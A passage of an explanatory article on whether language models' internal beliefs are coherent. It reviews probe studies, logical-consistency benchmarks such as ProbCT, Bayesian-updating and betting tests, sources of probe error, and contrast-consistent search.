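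The illegal turns had another cause. The vectors for more than 4,500 intersections share a small part of the activation space, so they overlap. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, which is rare in training, the signal for the true position weakens and the vector for a wrong intersection can become the most active. The model may then predict a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual position. When Beckmann and colleagues kept adding the correct position vector, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In all 146 pairs of rides they examined from the same-intersection test, the activations gave the correct intersection for both rides, even though 94 of the pairs failed the test.

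This is strong evidence that contradictory behaviour can come from a model with a coherent map, but it applies only to the models trained on random walks. In the models trained on shortest paths and noisy shortest paths, only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections met the same 90% standard, so the original diagnosis of incoherence still looks right for them. The result also complicates the choice between an incoherent model and a faulty probe. If a probe gives the wrong intersection during one of these slips, it may be correctly reading the activation of a model that has a good map but has lost track of its location.

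### The ProbCT tests

Richardson and colleagues looked for contradictions in general knowledge with ProbCT, a set of tests built on their ModelLog framework. It has five types of constraint:

- **Transitivity:** if a golden retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, then a golden retriever is a mammal.
- **Forward implication:** if a golden retriever is a dog, then it is a mammal.
- **Negation consistency:** exactly one of "a golden retriever is a dog" and its negation holds.
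- **Entity mutual exclusivity:** a golden retriever is either a mammal or a reptile, but not both.
- **Spatial mutual exclusivity:** Paris is either in France or in Germany, but not both.

The facts come from WordNet and YAGO, another knowledge base. A language model filtered out examples that were false, obscure, ambiguous or badly worded. Two people then checked samples of what remained, and each accepted at least 88% of the examples for every constraint.

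The 12 models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). All were pre-trained, meaning they had learned to predict text but had no further training as assistants. The score is the percentage of examples where the weighted model count exceeds its chance baseline. For comparison, the last row gives the expected score if every reading were an independent random number between 0 and 1.

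| Model | Transitivity | Forward implication | Negation | Entity exclusivity | Spatial exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 270M | 81.0 | 79.7 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 18.5 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 69.0 | 65.1 | 15.9 | 57.3 | 12.4 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 46.9 | 50.8 | 18.2 | 56.8 | 19.9 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 40.4 | 45.2 | 19.2 | 54.7 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 52.7 | 68.7 | 23.1 | 64.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 45.5 | 60.8 | 21.6 | 61.6 | 25.3 |
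| Llama-3.1 8B | 35.2 | 50.0 | 22.7 | 60.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 76.4 | 82.8 | 17.2 | 58.2 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 64.2 | 75.3 | 18.9 | 62.9 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 60.8 | 73.0 | 19.3 | 67.7 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.7 | 69.6 | 20.8 | 68.2 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.4 | 64.1 | 20.9 | 65.9 | 12.6 |
| Random readings | 66 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

On negation and spatial exclusivity, every model does much worse than random readings would. A pair passes these tests only if one reading is above 0.5 and the other is below it. Roughly four out of five negation pairs failed because the readings for the statement and its negation were on the same side of 0.5.

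Larger models also do worse on transitivity and forward implication in all three families, except that Qwen3 14B scores slightly higher than Qwen3 8B on transitivity. Individual examples show why. *Ctenocephalides felis* is the cat flea, so "flea" is a better completion than "insect" for "Ctenocephalides Felis is a type of". The smallest Gemma model gives "flea" an adjusted probability of 0.07 and "insect" 0.78, which fits the rule that fleas are insects. The largest gives "flea" 0.83 and "insect" 0.03, which badly violates the rule even though it favors the better answer.

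Token probabilities are not credences. "Flea" and "insect" compete for the same place in the sentence, so a model that becomes surer of one has less probability left for the other, even though both are true. ModelLog's adjustment for this adds a constant C to the log-odds of each word:

log-odds(adjusted) = log-odds(raw) + C

C is larger when the model spreads its probability over many plausible words. However, "flea" and "insect" follow the same opening and get the same C, so the adjustment can't change their order. C is also smallest when the model is most confident in one word, which is when the score for "insect" most needs raising. Transitivity has the same problem, since the first premise and the conclusion share an opening. The falling scores may therefore show that larger models prefer more specific words. Richardson and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that larger models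 are worse reasoners.

The negation results are harder to explain away. The two readings come from different contexts, so the words don't compete directly, and scores stayed between 8.5% and 23.1% under all three adjustment methods the researchers tried. Spatial exclusivity scores varied much more with the method, and Gemma-3 12B scored 23.8%, 44.4% or 59.4%.

Other tests suggest the opposite about model size. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, by Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, found that larger pre-trained models updated more consistently with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The paper also took credences from token probabilities, but it compared ratios between two options, so competition from other words cancels out.

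### Beliefs, updates and bets

Models trained as assistants can state their confidence or act on it, which allows more direct tests. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models' probability judgments often broke the rules of probability in ways that resembled human errors. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested how seven models changed their beliefs and whether they acted on them.

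In the first experiment, a model saw some of a patient's measurements and gave a probability p₁ that the patient had diabetes. It then saw the remaining measurements and gave a new probability, p₂. The researchers also obtained the model's probability for those remaining measurements if the patient had diabetes (L₁) and if not (L₀). By Bayes' theorem, the new probability should have been

p₂* = L₁p₁ / (L₁p₁ + L₀(1 − p₁))

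For example, if p₁ is 0.3, L₁ is 0.6 and L₀ is 0.2, the probability should rise to about 0.56. The average squared difference between p₂ and p₂* was 0.06 for the most consistent model, Llama 3.1 8B, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. A squared difference of 0.06 corresponds to a gap of about 24 percentage points. For every model except GPT-4o, p₂ also predicted the actual diagnosis less well than p₁ did, even though it was based on more information.

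In the second experiment, the models bet on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model that gives an event a 70% chance should bet on it if the market price implies 50%. No model's bets matched its stated or token-based confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models' bets often matched it less than half the time. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so they understood the task.

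Pal and colleagues take these results as evidence that models' internal pictures of the world are brittle. They also acknowledge that some of the inconsistency may come from poor methods of measuring confidence, and two of their results support that. When they changed the goal that the models were betting for, the models mostly kept betting on the same side, with a correlation of about 85% to 90%, so something stable that the confidence measure missed seems to have guided the bets. Another experiment tested whether models defend confident answers more often when a user challenges them. On a scale from −1 (perfectly inconsistent) to 1 (perfectly consistent), Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 on one set of factual questions when the researchers measured confidence by repeated sampling, but −0.89 when they used token probabilities.

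Newer models have replaced all seven, and some recent results are more favourable. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that a model's stated probabilities are fairly good measures of the beliefs that best explain its decisions, especially for highly capable models. Andrews cites work in which models widely violated the axioms of rational choice but did substantially better with more reasoning.

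A coherent model can also give different answers to the same question if the question is ambiguous or the model has no preference, as Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both explanations, asked each one 20 times, and had a language model sort the answers into incompatible positions. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic held the equivalent of about 1.06 positions per question. Models with extra training on a narrow task did much worse. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked who it was. The method counts only glaring contradictions, so it doesn't prove that the leading models are coherent. It does show, without using a probe, that training can make a model's answers seriously incoherent.

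### Whether the norms of belief apply

Even a clear contradiction between two predictions might not be a contradiction between beliefs. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish irrational systems from arational ones. An irrational system, such as a person with contradictory beliefs, violates norms that apply to it. Those norms don't apply at all to an arational system, such as a toaster.

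According to one argument, an internal state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. A false belief is defective, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. The internal states of a pre-trained model serve to predict text, and an inaccurate but simpler picture of the world would serve that purpose if it predicted the text better. Such states may represent the world, but on this argument they aren't beliefs. They can become beliefs through further training if human raters reward truthful answers, because that training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truth.

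This would exempt the models in ProbCT from the norms of coherence, but not necessarily the assistants that Pal and colleagues tested. The argument doesn't rule out deriving credences from token probabilities, and Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to do so. It does assume that a state's function comes from its training history. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* discusses another account, interpretationism, which attributes beliefs and desires to a system if treating it as rational predicts its actions well enough. On that account, extreme incoherence is evidence that a model has no beliefs, rather than incoherent ones. To have incoherent credences, a model must therefore be coherent enough to have credences at all.

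Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, ask a model for a probability and a decision in separate conversations, then check whether any rational agent with that credence could have behaved as the model did. For example, once a tester knows the stated probability of a disease, the patient's true condition shouldn't help predict the model's decision. If it does, the decision used information that the stated probability left out. The test avoids the question of what a model really believes. It can show that a stated probability is not the credence behind a decision, but passing it doesn't prove that the two are the same.

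### What the view predicts

If a violation comes from the model, it shouldn't depend on how a researcher measures it. A concept vector or a retrained probe should show violations on the same inputs and in the same direction. The violations should also match the model's answers. If the truth readings are high for "Rex is a dog" and low for "Rex is an animal", the model should tend to call Rex a dog and deny that he is an animal.

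Some violations already fail the first requirement. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Li, He and Li asked the model Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and whether it didn't. The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. The sum was off by an average of 0.293 with first-token probabilities, but by only 0.122 with probabilities the model stated. On average, the first-token sums were too low and the stated sums slightly too high. Much of the larger violation therefore seems to come from how the probabilities were read out.

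The second requirement is harder to apply because, under the conflicting-heuristics hypothesis, a model may supply a fact through one mechanism and judge it through another. A probe might read one mechanism while the answer comes from the other, so a mismatch wouldn't refute the hypothesis. To make the hypothesis testable, its supporters have to specify in advance which answers should match which readings. The narrowly trained models in the study by Graham and colleagues seem a good place to start, since their contradictions are plain in their answers. Those models are based on GPT-4.1, whose activations outsiders can't read, so the test would need similar models with open weights.

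## The view that violations show a faulty probe

Suppose a model's concepts are coherent, so that whenever its activations represent a dog, they also represent an animal. A researcher runs a "dog" probe and an "animal" probe on 10,000 photographs. Dogs appear in 1% of the photographs, and animals, including dogs, appear in 10%. Each probe is right 95% of the time, both when its concept is present and when it is absent, and the two probes' errors are independent.

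| Photographs | Number | "Dog" probe fires | "Dog" fires but "animal" doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 100 | 95 | 4.75 |
| Other animals | 900 | 45 | 2.25 |
| No animal | 9,000 | 450 | 427.5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 590 | 434.5 |

The dog probe fires on 5.9% of the photographs, and on about 74% of those the animal probe does not fire. The measured violation rate is therefore about 74%, even though the model never breaks the rule. People who blame the probe think many reported violations arise this way, because each readout has some measurement error and those errors add up in a test that uses several readouts.

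Nearly all the conflicts come from photographs with no animal in them, where the dog probe fires by mistake and the animal probe is usually right not to fire. A perfect animal probe would raise the conflict rate slightly, to 450 / 590, or 76%, while a perfect dog probe would cut it to 5%. When dogs are rare and the dog probe fires without the animal probe, the dog probe is the first thing to check.

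### Base rates, cutoffs and shared errors

In this example, only 95 of the dog probe's 590 detections are dogs. A probe that never fired would be right on 99% of the photographs, so 95% accuracy is poor here. Researchers often test probes on balanced sets, in which half the inputs contain the concept, and on such a set about 95% of the same probe's detections would be correct.

The share of detections that are correct is called precision. It depends on the base rate π, which is the share of inputs that contain the concept:

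precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

TPR is the share of inputs with the concept on which the probe fires, and FPR is the same share for inputs without it. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect with a program that detects economic announcements from sudden moves in the price of US stock futures. When the program searched the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, all of its detections were real announcements. On the first Fridays of each month, when the US often publishes employment figures, 91% were real. When it searched a wider range of business days for inflation figures, 18.3% were real. Averaging the precision of the first two searches would have predicted 95.5% for the third, while the formula predicted 17.7%.

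Violation rates depend on base rates in the same way. If half the photographs showed dogs and another tenth showed other animals, violations would occur on only 8.6% of the dog probe's firings with the same two probes. A violation rate measured on a balanced test set therefore isn't directly comparable to one measured on ordinary photographs or text.

The violation rate also depends on the probes' cutoffs. If the researcher raises the dog probe's cutoff until it catches only 80% of dogs but fires on just 0.1% of other photographs, it fires about 90 times in the original collection, and the violation rate falls from 74% to 14%. If the researcher instead lowers the animal probe's cutoff until it catches 99% of animals but also fires on 20% of photographs without one, the rate falls only to 61%. Most of that improvement comes from photographs on which both probes wrongly fire.

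The probes' errors needn't be independent, and this can change the result even more. With the same 5% error rate in each row of the table, the violation rate could be anything from 0 to about 85%, so two fairly good probes can still conflict. The rate would be 0 if both probes fired wrongly on the same photographs without animals, and the animal probe never missed an animal when the dog probe fired. Probes for related concepts probably share many mistakes, since they read the same activations and may learn from similar photographs, so two faulty probes can agree.

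Classifiers in biology have produced similar violations where no model's beliefs could be at fault. In *Consistent probabilistic outputs for protein function prediction*, Obozinski, Lanckriet and colleagues (2008) trained separate classifiers for 2,931 functions in the Gene Ontology, using data such as gene activity and protein interactions. In this hierarchy, a protein with a specific function also has the more general ones above it. On 2,000 test proteins, the classifiers gave the specific function a higher probability than the general one in 10.96% of parent-child pairs. The correct labels follow the hierarchy, so the conflicts came from the classifiers. *Integration of relational and hierarchical network information for protein function prediction* also describes such violations as "not uncommon" when methods predict each function separately.

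In the study by Obozinski and colleagues, the classifiers made two kinds of error on one protein. They wrongly rejected some general functions, including "catalytic activity", while correctly accepting more specific ones. They also wrongly accepted a specific function while correctly rejecting the two general ones above it. A violation alone therefore doesn't show whether the general or the specific classification is wrong.

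Most of these conflicts were small. The two probabilities differed by more than 0.5 in 4,645 cases, or about one in 200. Ordinary classifier error explains many small violations better than many large ones, unless the classifiers are much less accurate than these.

### Probes that learn the surroundings

The calculation above assumes that a probe detects the right concept and sometimes makes mistakes. But the probe may have learned something else that tends to appear with the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how well a probe can perform without learning the concept. They used ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 kinds of object, including cars, dogs and buildings.

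For each object, they first trained an ordinary linear probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They then collected 50 images without the object that the probe had misclassified, and trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from ordinary images without the object. For cars, the false positives often showed roads and buildings. Both probes were tested on detecting the object in the same balanced test set, although the second had been trained without any labelled examples of it. Over all 148 objects, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

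The two probes for the same object also had similar weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). Ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Some of the similarity between the two probes arises because the second was trained on images selected using the first. The 74% accuracy is stronger evidence, since it shows that a probe can score fairly well by detecting only what usually accompanies an object.

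In another test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of test images with random ones. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%. The best alternative design, which learned from outlines of the objects and ignored their position, reached 61%. Pasting an object onto an unrelated background may also confuse ResNet50 itself, so the probes may not account for the whole drop. The ordinary probes also capture at least part of the concept. Moving activations in the direction of the dog probe raised ResNet50's scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most unrelated classes.

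These mistakes affect logical tests differently. A "car" probe that fires on empty roads will break the rule that cars are vehicles, unless the "vehicle" probe fires on them too. Many of the dog probe's false positives showed other animals, so they don't break the rule that dogs are animals. But they could break mutual exclusion if the dog and cat probes both fire on a cat. A researcher who tested only the rule that dogs are animals would miss this fault.

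Language-model probes have similar problems. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which early-layer features contribute to a probe's output. A few features for derogatory language largely explained a toxicity probe's confidence, which may be reasonable, since toxic text often contains insults. But in a probe for the sentiment of film reviews, the feature with the largest coefficient fired almost equally on positive and negative reviews, so it tracked the style of a review rather than the reviewer's opinion.

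Sparse autoencoders can fail without any biased training labels. One cause is absorption, where a general feature doesn't fire on inputs that activate a more specific one.

### A relation that concept vectors miss

Gangloff's study of mathematical concepts provides the clearest evidence that a readout can miss a relation present in a model's activations. Mathematics suits this test because definitions settle which concepts include which. Of the study's 201 concepts, 101 are structures, such as groups, rings and trees. The others include theorems, methods of proof and particular objects, such as the integers.

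Gangloff arranged the structures in an inclusion graph, where an arrow runs from one structure to another if every instance of the first is an instance of the second. For example, every field is a ring, so arrows lead from "field" to "ring", and "ring" is an ancestor of "field". The main test used 97 structures and 520 pairs, each consisting of a structure and one of its ancestors.

A language model wrote up to 90 short texts about each concept, with instructions not to name it, although 38% of the texts did so anyway. Gangloff ran these texts through four other models, recorded the activation at the last token of each text and computed the concept vectors. The measure of how strongly texts about a concept c register on the vector of another concept c′ is a ratio:

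r(c → c′) = (mean score of texts about c on c′) / (mean score of texts about c′ on c′)

The value of r is 1 if texts about fields score as high on "ring" as texts about rings do, and 0 if they score no higher than an average text. The containment test checks whether r is higher for an ancestor than for an unrelated structure at the same distance in the graph. The direction test checks whether r is higher from "field" to "ring" than from "ring" to "field". Each result is the share of comparisons consistent with inclusion, so guessing would give 0.5. The table shows the results for the middle layer that the study reports in most detail, with 95% intervals in brackets.

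| Source of the vectors | Direction | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.56 (0.47–0.65) | 0.55 (0.43–0.66) |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 0.57 (0.48–0.66) | 0.50 (0.38–0.63) |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.57 (0.49–0.65) | 0.51 (0.39–0.64) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.54 (0.45–0.62) | 0.52 (0.41–0.64) |
| Word statistics | 0.47 (0.38–0.58) | 0.50 (0.39–0.62) |

Every interval includes 0.5. Matching the distances made a big difference. In a separate comparison without matching, R1-Qwen-7B's vectors ranked a structure's parent above an unrelated structure 90% of the time. The vectors mainly encode how close two topics are, though a researcher who saw only the unmatched comparison might have concluded that they encode inclusion.

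The last row of the table is a baseline without a neural network, which replaces the activations with weighted counts of the words and word pairs in each text, compressed to 512 numbers. These word statistics reflect distance in the graph at least as well as the models' concept vectors. After Gangloff removed the part of the models' ratios that word statistics could predict, the remainder no longer fell with distance. Word statistics also better identified which concept a text was about, with an AUC of 0.98 compared with 0.72 to 0.79 for the concept vectors at most layers. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

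The result at chance makes a strong trace of inclusion in the vectors unlikely but doesn't rule out a weak one. The intervals are wide, and all four models are slightly above 0.5 on direction. In R1-Qwen-7B, the average ratio was higher for ancestors than for unrelated structures at distance 3 (0.42 vs. 0.37), distance 4 (0.34 vs. 0.22) and distance 5 (0.26 vs. 0.18).

Gangloff then used a truth probe to check whether the models themselves lacked the relation. The test depends on near misses, in which an object belongs to a structure's parent but not to the structure itself. For example, the six ways of rearranging three objects form a group called S₃, but it is not an abelian group, in which the order of two operations makes no difference. "S₃ is an abelian group" is a near miss, while the same statement about the integers is true. The full set had 2,604 statements, including negated ones,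 and 264 were near misses.

When testing a structure, Gangloff trained the probe only on statements about other structures, so it couldn't memorise which objects belonged to the one being tested. The AUC for separating near misses from true membership statements was about 0.85 in R1-Qwen-7B and 0.98 in R1-Qwen-32B. A probe trained on word counts scored 0.20 in the same test, so it usually ranked the false statements higher. The word-count probe scored 0.58 when the training data left out an object instead of a structure.

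The truth probe might have learned only that some objects belong to many structures. To check, Gangloff averaged each object's activations across structures, which removed the information about the structure. A probe trained on these averages scored only 0.41 to 0.43, so the original probe must have used the combination of object and structure.

The relation could also be read with a vector made by simple subtraction, as long as the researcher chose different inputs. The "statement direction" is the mean activation on true statements of the form "x is a c" minus the mean on false ones. The "question direction" is the mean activation for objects inside the structure minus the mean for objects outside it, taken at the name of x in questions such as "Is x a c?", before the model reaches the name of the structure. The table shows the AUC for separating a structure's instances from other objects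 in R1-Qwen-32B. None of the vectors used data about the object being scored, except that the original concept vectors came from texts about concepts in general.

| Tested on | Concept vector | Statement direction | Question direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts about the objects | 0.54–0.59 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.73–0.89 |
| Statements | 0.45–0.67 | 0.80–0.91 | 0.66–0.73 |
| Questions | 0.44–0.52 | 0.60–0.70 | 0.82–0.89 |

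The original concept vectors failed because they measure what a text is about. They gave "the integers are not a field" about the same "field" score as "the integers are a field". Texts about S₃ scored higher on "abelian group" than texts about the integers did, probably because S₃ is the standard first example of a non-abelian group. The vectors do work as measures of topic, but the inclusion rule doesn't directly apply to topics.

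Steering, the usual way to validate a concept vector, did little to reveal this problem. It involves adding the vector to the model's activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. In texts already about a more specific concept, adding the parent concept's vector to R1-Qwen-7B raised the frequency of the parent's name from 0.51 to as much as 0.73 per 100 words. In unrelated mathematical answers, the name almost never appeared with or without steering. These weak effects show that the vector has some connection with the concept, but they don't show whether it captures inclusion.

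Several of the negative results come from small samples. The steering tests used 12 parent-child pairs. Another test, of whether a structure's vector is a combination of the vectors for the concepts in its definition, covered only 14 structures. The best combination explained about 20% of the vector, compared with 12% to 17% for random concepts. The membership tests used 18 objects that had their own texts, and the hardest comparisons used only six pairs of objects, such as S₃ and the integers for "abelian group". On texts about the objects, even the two improved vectors got at most two of the six pairs right. In R1-Qwen-32B, the truth probe got all six right in every wording, but it was tested on explicit statements about membership, which is an easier task.

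The results therefore support the view that the concept vectors fail to capture inclusion that is present in these models. They don't prove that the models are coherent, because a linear probe can find information that a model doesn't use when it answers a question, and some of the smaller model's errors on near misses could come from the model itself.

### When blaming the probe explains too much

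Gangloff had independent evidence against the concept vectors, because the missing relation appeared in another readout of the same model. Without such evidence, someone could still blame the probe for every violation. But if agreement counts as evidence that the model is coherent and conflict counts only against the probe, the claim that the model is coherent becomes untestable, because no reading could count against it.

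Philosophers had a similar dispute about human reasoning. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people descriptions of a person and asked how likely that person was to belong to various groups. People sometimes judged "Republican lawyer" more likely than "lawyer", which breaks the same kind of rule as detecting "dog" without "animal". In *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981), L. Jonathan Cohen argued that results like this can't show that people are irrational. He thought people have a sound underlying ability to reason but sometimes fail to apply it, just as speakers who know the grammar of their language still make slips of the tongue. He also thought the rules of good reasoning come from people's own intuitions, so evidence that their underlying ability follows different rules would be a reason to revise the accepted ones.

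Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, replied that people may differ in their underlying ability to reason, just as they differ in the grammar they have learned, so whether that ability is sound is a matter for evidence. He described a puzzle in which people choose which cards they need to turn over to test a rule. Only 5 of 128 university students got it right, and the mistakes followed a pattern. Some people kept to their answer even after a card they had called unnecessary showed that the rule was false, which looks more like a faulty way of reasoning than a slip.

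A similar distinction between random and persistent errors can make claims about models testable. *Latent Coherence* (2026) checks whether models' stated probabilities obey the law of total probability. For example, the probability of rain tomorrow should equal the average of its probabilities with and without a storm, weighted by how likely the storm is. The study asks some questions in three wordings and describes each deviation from the law as

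r(i, k) = μ(i) + e(i, k)

where i is the question, k is the wording, μ is the persistent deviation and e is random variation between wordings. If the random parts are independent and have variance σ², the average of the three deviations has an expected square of μ² + σ²/3. Subtracting an estimate of σ²/3 leaves the persistent part. A model that is noisy but coherent should score about 0.

A researcher could do the same with probes, retraining them on different samples instead of rewording questions. This would remove random errors but not shared ones. If every training sample contains cars on roads, every "car" probe may learn to detect roads, in which case the violation will persist. Ruling out shared errors requires control experiments that change what the probe can learn.

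Trying many readouts creates the opposite risk, because a researcher who stops at the first one that obeys the rules may have found it by luck or built the rules into it. Gangloff reduced this risk by testing the truth probe on structures absent from its training data.

People who blame the model can make an equally untestable claim. Hess and Levine suggest a version of the conflicting-heuristics hypothesis in which each of several probes represents one of the model's heuristics. Interpreting every set of probes this way would make any conflict between them count as a conflict inside the model, even if a badly trained probe caused it.

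Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for treating an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across different subjects, and use by the model in producing its output. Each requirement is a matter of degree, so a representation can be somewhat incoherent and still count as a belief. If a probe's readings are accurate across many subjects and reflect something the model uses, a violation is much harder to blame on the probe. Herrmann and Levinstein also accept that a model may have no representation that meets the requirements, in which case it probably isn't useful to say that it has beliefs.

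The faulty-probe explanation is better when it predicts where violations will occur. In the dog example, if the errors are independent, about 98% of the conflicts should fall on photographs with no animal in them. A researcher can check this by labelling the photographs. If most of the conflicts fall on photographs of dogs, independent errors at those rates can't explain them.

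## The view that consistency can find beliefs without labels

Researchers usually train a truth probe on statements that people have labeled true or false. This makes it hard to train one for questions that people can't answer or tend to get wrong, where it would help most. Some researchers hope to replace the labels with logic. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and "Rex is a dog" can't be true if "Rex is an animal" is false. Few other properties of a statement follow rules like these, so these researchers argue that a readout that follows them across many statements probably tracks truth, or at least what the model takes to be true.

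The strength of this argument depends on how many other readouts would pass the same test. Suppose a model's activations contain one feature for truth, which passes, and 1,000 other features that might pass by accident. If each of those has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing, the expected number of accidental passes is 0.1, and a readout that passes is ten times as likely to be the truth feature as one of the others. If the chance is 1 in 100, about ten of the others should pass, and the odds are ten to one against a passing readout being the truth feature.

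A model that has learned a popular myth might also have false beliefs that are consistent with each other. Experiments usually score readouts against the correct answers, which tests for belief only where the model's beliefs are likely to be true.

### Estimating errors without an answer key

In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017), Platanios, Poon and colleagues had the more modest aim of estimating how often classifiers were wrong about what a noun phrase names. The classifiers were part of Never-Ending Language Learning (NELL), a program that collected facts from web pages.

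A phrase can't name both a city and an animal. If a "city" classifier and an "animal" classifier both accept the same 8% of phrases, at least one of them is wrong on each of those phrases, so their error rates must add up to at least 8%. We can calculate this minimum without labels, but it doesn't show which classifier is wrong. To find out, Platanios and colleagues compared several classifiers for each category. If most of them classify "Paris" as a city and only one classifies it as an animal, that one is probably wrong.

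Their method treats the true labels and the error rates as unknowns and estimates them together, using rules that connect the two:

- If a classifier is not making an error, its output matches the true label. If it is making one, the output doesn't match.
- If a phrase really names a city, a classifier that calls it an animal is making an error.
- If a phrase really names a cat, a classifier that denies it is an animal is making an error.

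The method applies the rules by degrees, using Łukasiewicz fuzzy logic. Suppose the current estimate that "Paris" is a city is 0.8, and one classifier gives it 0.9 for "animal". The second rule then requires that classifier's error rate to be at least 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. If the current estimate of the error rate is 0.2, it falls short by 0.5. Each classifier has only one error rate per category, so a single disagreement over Paris has little effect on the estimate, but many such disagreements push it up. The method looks for the labels and error rates that minimize the weighted total of all the shortfalls.

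The researchers tested this on 553,940 noun phrases and six classifiers. With seven mutually exclusive categories, from birds to rivers, the estimated error rates differed from the real ones by 0.152, compared with 0.229 for the best competing method. The 0.152 seems to be a sum over the six classifiers, so the average difference would be about 2.5 percentage points per classifier. With 11 categories that also had inclusion rules, the figures were 0.180 and 0.291.

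It's less clear how much of the improvement came from the logical rules, because the new method also outperformed the other methods, mostly by smaller margins, on two data sets with no rules between categories, where it relied only on the classifiers' agreement.

The rules do help with a problem that agreement can't solve. If every classifier with an estimated error rate of 10% really had one of 90%, and every true label were the opposite of the inferred one, the classifiers would agree with each other exactly as often. Exclusion rules can eliminate this flipped solution. If Paris is labeled a city and not a bird, fish, mammal, country, lake or river, flipping the labels puts it in all six of those other categories, which the rules forbid. Where the rules don't eliminate the flipped solution, Platanios and colleagues assume that most classifiers do better than chance.

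This is good evidence that logical rules can help measure errors. But NELL's developers had built each classifier to detect a particular category, so only its error rate was unknown. Finding a model's beliefs without labels is harder because the researcher starts without a truth probe.

### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses a logical rule to find the probe itself. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) turn each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text in each pair is true and the other false, but the method uses no labels showing which is which. They run both texts through the model and record the activation at the last token of each.

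The most obvious difference between the two texts is their last word. A probe that merely detected "Yes" would output 1 for the first text and 0 for the second every time, which satisfies the rule for negation perfectly and reveals nothing about cats. To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the mean activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" texts:

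ã_yes = a_yes − μ_yes,  ã_no = a_no − μ_no

They then train an ordinary linear probe on these adjusted activations. It gives each text a probability of being true, p_yes or p_no, and the training adjusts its weights to minimise the average of this loss over all the pairs:

loss = (p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term is the consistency term. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own it would accept a probe that always outputs 0.5, so the second, the confidence term, pushes the smaller of the two probabilities towards zero. Some examples:

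| p_yes | p_no | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

To answer a question, Burns and colleagues average p_yes with 1 − p_no. In the first row this gives (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, so the answer is "yes".

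"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" interprets the confidence term in the CCS loss as another law of logic, that every statement is either true or false. This is reasonable for clear-cut questions, but it requires more than coherence. Credences of 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails are coherent, but the loss penalises them because it favours a definite true or false answer for each statement.

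CCS also can't determine which of its two groups of statements is the true one, because opposite answers can have the same loss, as in the first two rows of the table. Swapping true and false still satisfies the negation constraint, though it would violate exclusion among seven categories. Burns and colleagues suggest using conjunctions to identify the true group. If two statements fall in different groups, one must be true and the other false, so "both are true" must be false, and the group containing that sentence is the false one. This requires a model that handles "and" correctly. In their experiments, they tried both labelings and reported the better accuracy, which uses a small amount of information from the correct answers.

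The experiments covered ten data sets, with tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews or choosing the right ending for a story. The table compares the accuracy of CCS with asking the model directly (after adjusting its answers so that each option came up half the time) and with a probe trained on labels:

| Model | Asking directly | CCS | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
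| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |
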